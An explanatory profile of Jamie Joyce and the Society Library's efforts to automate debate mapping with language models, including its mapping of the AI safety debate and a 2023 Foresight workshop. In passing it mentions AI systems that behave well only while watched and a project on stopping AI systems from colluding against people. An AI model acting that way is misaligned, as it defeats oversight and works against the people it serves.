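Posting on Hacker News as JamieTheJoyce, she wrote that her team was automating its maps with language models and "agentic search tools". These tools use a language model to plan a series of searches, read the results and decide what to look for next. She linked to examples of the team's progress and asked for feedback. The post is undated, but tools of this kind became common only around 2025, so it is probably no older than that.

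She did not say which steps the software performs without help. The tools she named suggest that it gathers sources, extracts claims and proposes links between them. It is less clear who approves the links and who decides how the questions and positions are worded. She gave her fullest description of how people and software might share the work in 2022, when the software was still an idea.

### What she expected in 2022

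Joyce recorded her interview with The Jim Rutt Show shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A volunteer had been writing prompts for a language model to carry out separate parts of the Society Library's method, and Joyce said the model did them extremely well. She didn't say which parts, or how anyone had judged the results.

Each claim in a debate map needs a record of its source, so a single prompt and answer was not enough to build the map. Joyce thought her team would have to combine several components, perhaps smaller models with their own inputs and instructions, and build the map from their outputs. The finished tool would take in material, break it into claims, arrange them and show analysts what research remained, so that the library could keep up with a debate as it happened. Joyce expected that people would probably always be involved.

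The models' reasoning impressed her most. People find it hard to set out every premise that leads to a conclusion, but she said AI seemed to have no problem doing it. She overstated the ability of the 2022 models, which often wrote fluent arguments with steps that did not follow.

She was more cautious about what the models knew, and doubted that AI companies had trained them on many of the government reports her analysts used. Some groups building language models, though not OpenAI directly, had asked her for such data, so she inferred that they lacked it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a company might want a cleaner copy of something it already has. Joyce had just joined the Internet Archive to work on collecting these records, and her argument supported that project.

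Models with search tools can now read a report that was never in their training data, but only if they can find a working copy. The dead links in the federal data catalogue show that they may not find one.

Joyce also objected to how search engines and chatbots answered questions. She argued that people get a reply and assume all is well, although many of their questions are broad, vague and open to debate. She wanted to show readers the range of answers, with the evidence for each, and thought this mattered most for questions about what people ought to do. Chatbots will now list the main positions on nuclear power if asked, so the range of answers no longer sets a debate map apart. The map's remaining advantage is that readers can trace each claim to the passage where someone made it.

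Rutt hoped that future models would cite their sources and pick the best one, as a good academic author does. Joyce replied that the software need not choose. For each claim, the Society Library lists every quotation in which its analysts have found it, and readers could sort or filter the list. Rutt countered that nobody has time to read seven papers to check one sentence. His objection is reasonable. A long list can also make a claim look better supported than it is, because ten articles may all repeat one report.

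### Mapping the debate about AI

On 31 March 2023, the Society Library, which was already using AI as a tool, announced that it was mapping arguments about AI safety and alignment. AI safety is research into preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, and alignment is the part of that research that tries to make them act as people intend.

In June, Filmer (2023) posted *Society Library seeking contributions for canonical AI Safety debate map* on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Filmer, who wrote as a fan rather than a member of the Society Library, passed on its request for experts to suggest papers, articles, positions and even group chats that it should know about. The post also advertised a hackathon on using AI to curate, map and communicate knowledge, held on Tuesday nights at the Internet Archive's building in San Francisco.

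Group chats would have included arguments that never appear in published papers, though readers cannot check a private conversation as they can a public document. Asking on LessWrong also risked biasing the map, because the site's readers tend to worry about AI more than most people do. A map that relied on their suggestions could under-represent people who think the dangers are exaggerated, or who care more about harms that AI is already causing. Joyce's analysts would have had to look for those views elsewhere, as their usual method requires.

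Some of this work had been published by July 2024, when the podcast You Are Not So Smart linked to "The Society Library's Analysis of AI Debates". The podcast's page has no description of the analysis, and it is unclear from the page whether this is the map that Filmer had publicised.

### The 2023 Foresight workshop

Joyce took the idea to AI researchers at a Foresight Institute workshop on 10 and 11 July 2023. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller (2023) report in *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* that sixty researchers, engineers and funders attended the event at the Internet Archive, including staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Foresight Institute's page for the recording of her talk, *Bridging to the Gap to the Security Field @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, she discussed applying her methods to AI safety. The page's summary does not mention computer security, despite the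 title.

She proposed mapping arguments about AI safety as her analysts had mapped arguments about nuclear power. Newcomers could learn the field faster from a map than from years of scattered papers and forum threads, and researchers could add to a shared body of knowledge. She also named two obstacles: extracting chains of reasoning from ordinary prose and linking premises by their meaning.

A claim from another talk at the workshop shows why the first is difficult. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that existing alignment techniques would not work on superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. To map that argument, someone has to identify its premises, which might be that people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand, or that a system could behave well only while people are watching. These premises call for different evidence and invite different objections.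 If a speaker states neither, software that supplies one is guessing what the speaker meant, even if the resulting argument is sound.

This also explains how Joyce could praise the models' reasoning in 2022 and list reasoning as an obstacle seven months later. Producing a plausible chain of premises is easier than recovering the one a particular person had in mind. Language models reason far better now than they did in 2023, so writing out a valid argument is no longer much of an obstacle. But they still have to guess the person's premises, and a better model's guesses may be harder to notice because the premises it invents will be more convincing.

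The second obstacle is that people use the same word to mean different things, or use different words when they mean the same thing. One claim about "alignment" may be about whether a chatbot follows its user's instructions, and another about whether a powerful system would pursue goals that are good for humanity. Software that merged the two claims would attach evidence to the wrong argument.

This problem gets worse as the map grows. The 5,862 entries in the Diablo Canyon map form about 17 million possible pairs, and 100,000 entries would form about 5 billion. A practical program would therefore compare only entries that look similar, but it could miss related claims that differ in wording or topic. For example, a study of an earthquake fault may bear on the price of electricity, because strengthening a power plant costs money.

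At the workshop, Joyce also worked on automation with Brendon Wong of Cosmic and Rob Luke of AE Studio, two technology organisations. According to Foresight Institute's *Working Group 7*, they planned to generate maps automatically from text, podcasts and videos, and already had a proof of concept and staff who could start work. They suggested that people could use the maps to make decisions, look up information or inform prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. They also proposed using the maps to improve the logical reasoning of AI systems. This last use would need particular care, because a model that learned from a map made by another model could inherit its mistakes.

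Participants could vote for the projects they thought most promising, and Duettmann and colleagues list the mapping proposal as one of three winners. The others were a personal AI assistant that protects its user's privacy and a study of how to stop AI systems from colluding against people. The vote suggests that specialists found the idea attractive, but it did not test the software.

Colleen McKenzie of the AI Objectives Institute presented Talk to the City, the institute's AI tool for public disagreements, which groups similar views and lets people explore them through chatbots. Joyce's approach needs greater accuracy, because a wrong link in a debate map can change what appears to support a conclusion, whereas a misplaced opinion in a group does limited damage.

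### From AI debates to AI-built maps

By July 2024, Joyce was mapping debates about AI, according to her biography on You Are Not So Smart, partly by "creating AI models" to gather arguments from several sides and set out their structure. This could mean that the Society Library trained its own models or that it prompted other companies' models. The second is more likely, because Joyce mentions only language models and search tools in her Hacker News post, and because prompting existing models would be far cheaper for an organisation of this size.

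That month she also spoke at Startupfest, a conference for new companies. It lists her in four sessions under the heading "Truth & AI", including one on how AI companies were dealing with the problem of truth. Another, Startupfest's *The Business of Truth* (2024), was a 40-minute panel on 10 July on what would persuade society to see truth-seeking technologies as the better investment. The listings give the organisers' questions but not her answers.

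The Society Library also ran what the podcast You Are Not So Smart calls a "Town Hall Experiment". Its page links to the experiment without describing it, and it is unclear from the name alone whether it involved AI or a real public meeting.

The argument for automation is that it would save time. The Diablo Canyon map took 8,000 hours to build, an average of about 80 minutes per entry. If software drafted the entries and a person spent five minutes checking each one against its source, checking the whole map would take about 490 hours. But at the same rate, checking a map with 100,000 entries would take more than 8,000 hours, as much time as the original map took to build. Joyce would then have to check only a sample or use software for the checking too.

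Joyce once planned for human analysts to label the same material independently. Several AI models could do this too, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

Comparing the software's output with the handmade map would be a better test. Joyce's team could give the software the same 5,000 or so sources and count how many of the nine positions it finds, how many claims it misses and how many links it gets wrong. Her Hacker News post includes no such comparison. The handmade map is unfinished, so some of the software's apparent errors might be claims that the analysts missed.

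### AI risk and regulation

In the Rutt interview and the Hacker News post, Joyce does not say how dangerous she thinks AI is or how governments should regulate it. The summaries of her Foresight talks do not include her views on these questions either. Her decision to map the AI safety debate is not evidence of her own position, because the Society Library aims to include every position.

When models' false statements came up on The Jim Rutt Show, Joyce pointed out that people make things up too, but said accuracy really matters if people are going to rely on these systems. She also mentioned AI-generated content as part of the flood of information that tempts editors to sound more certain than they should. She came closest to saying how AI companies should behave at the end of the interview, when she said she hoped they had values and a culture to guide them, as her own organisation does,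 because people's relationship with information is so important.
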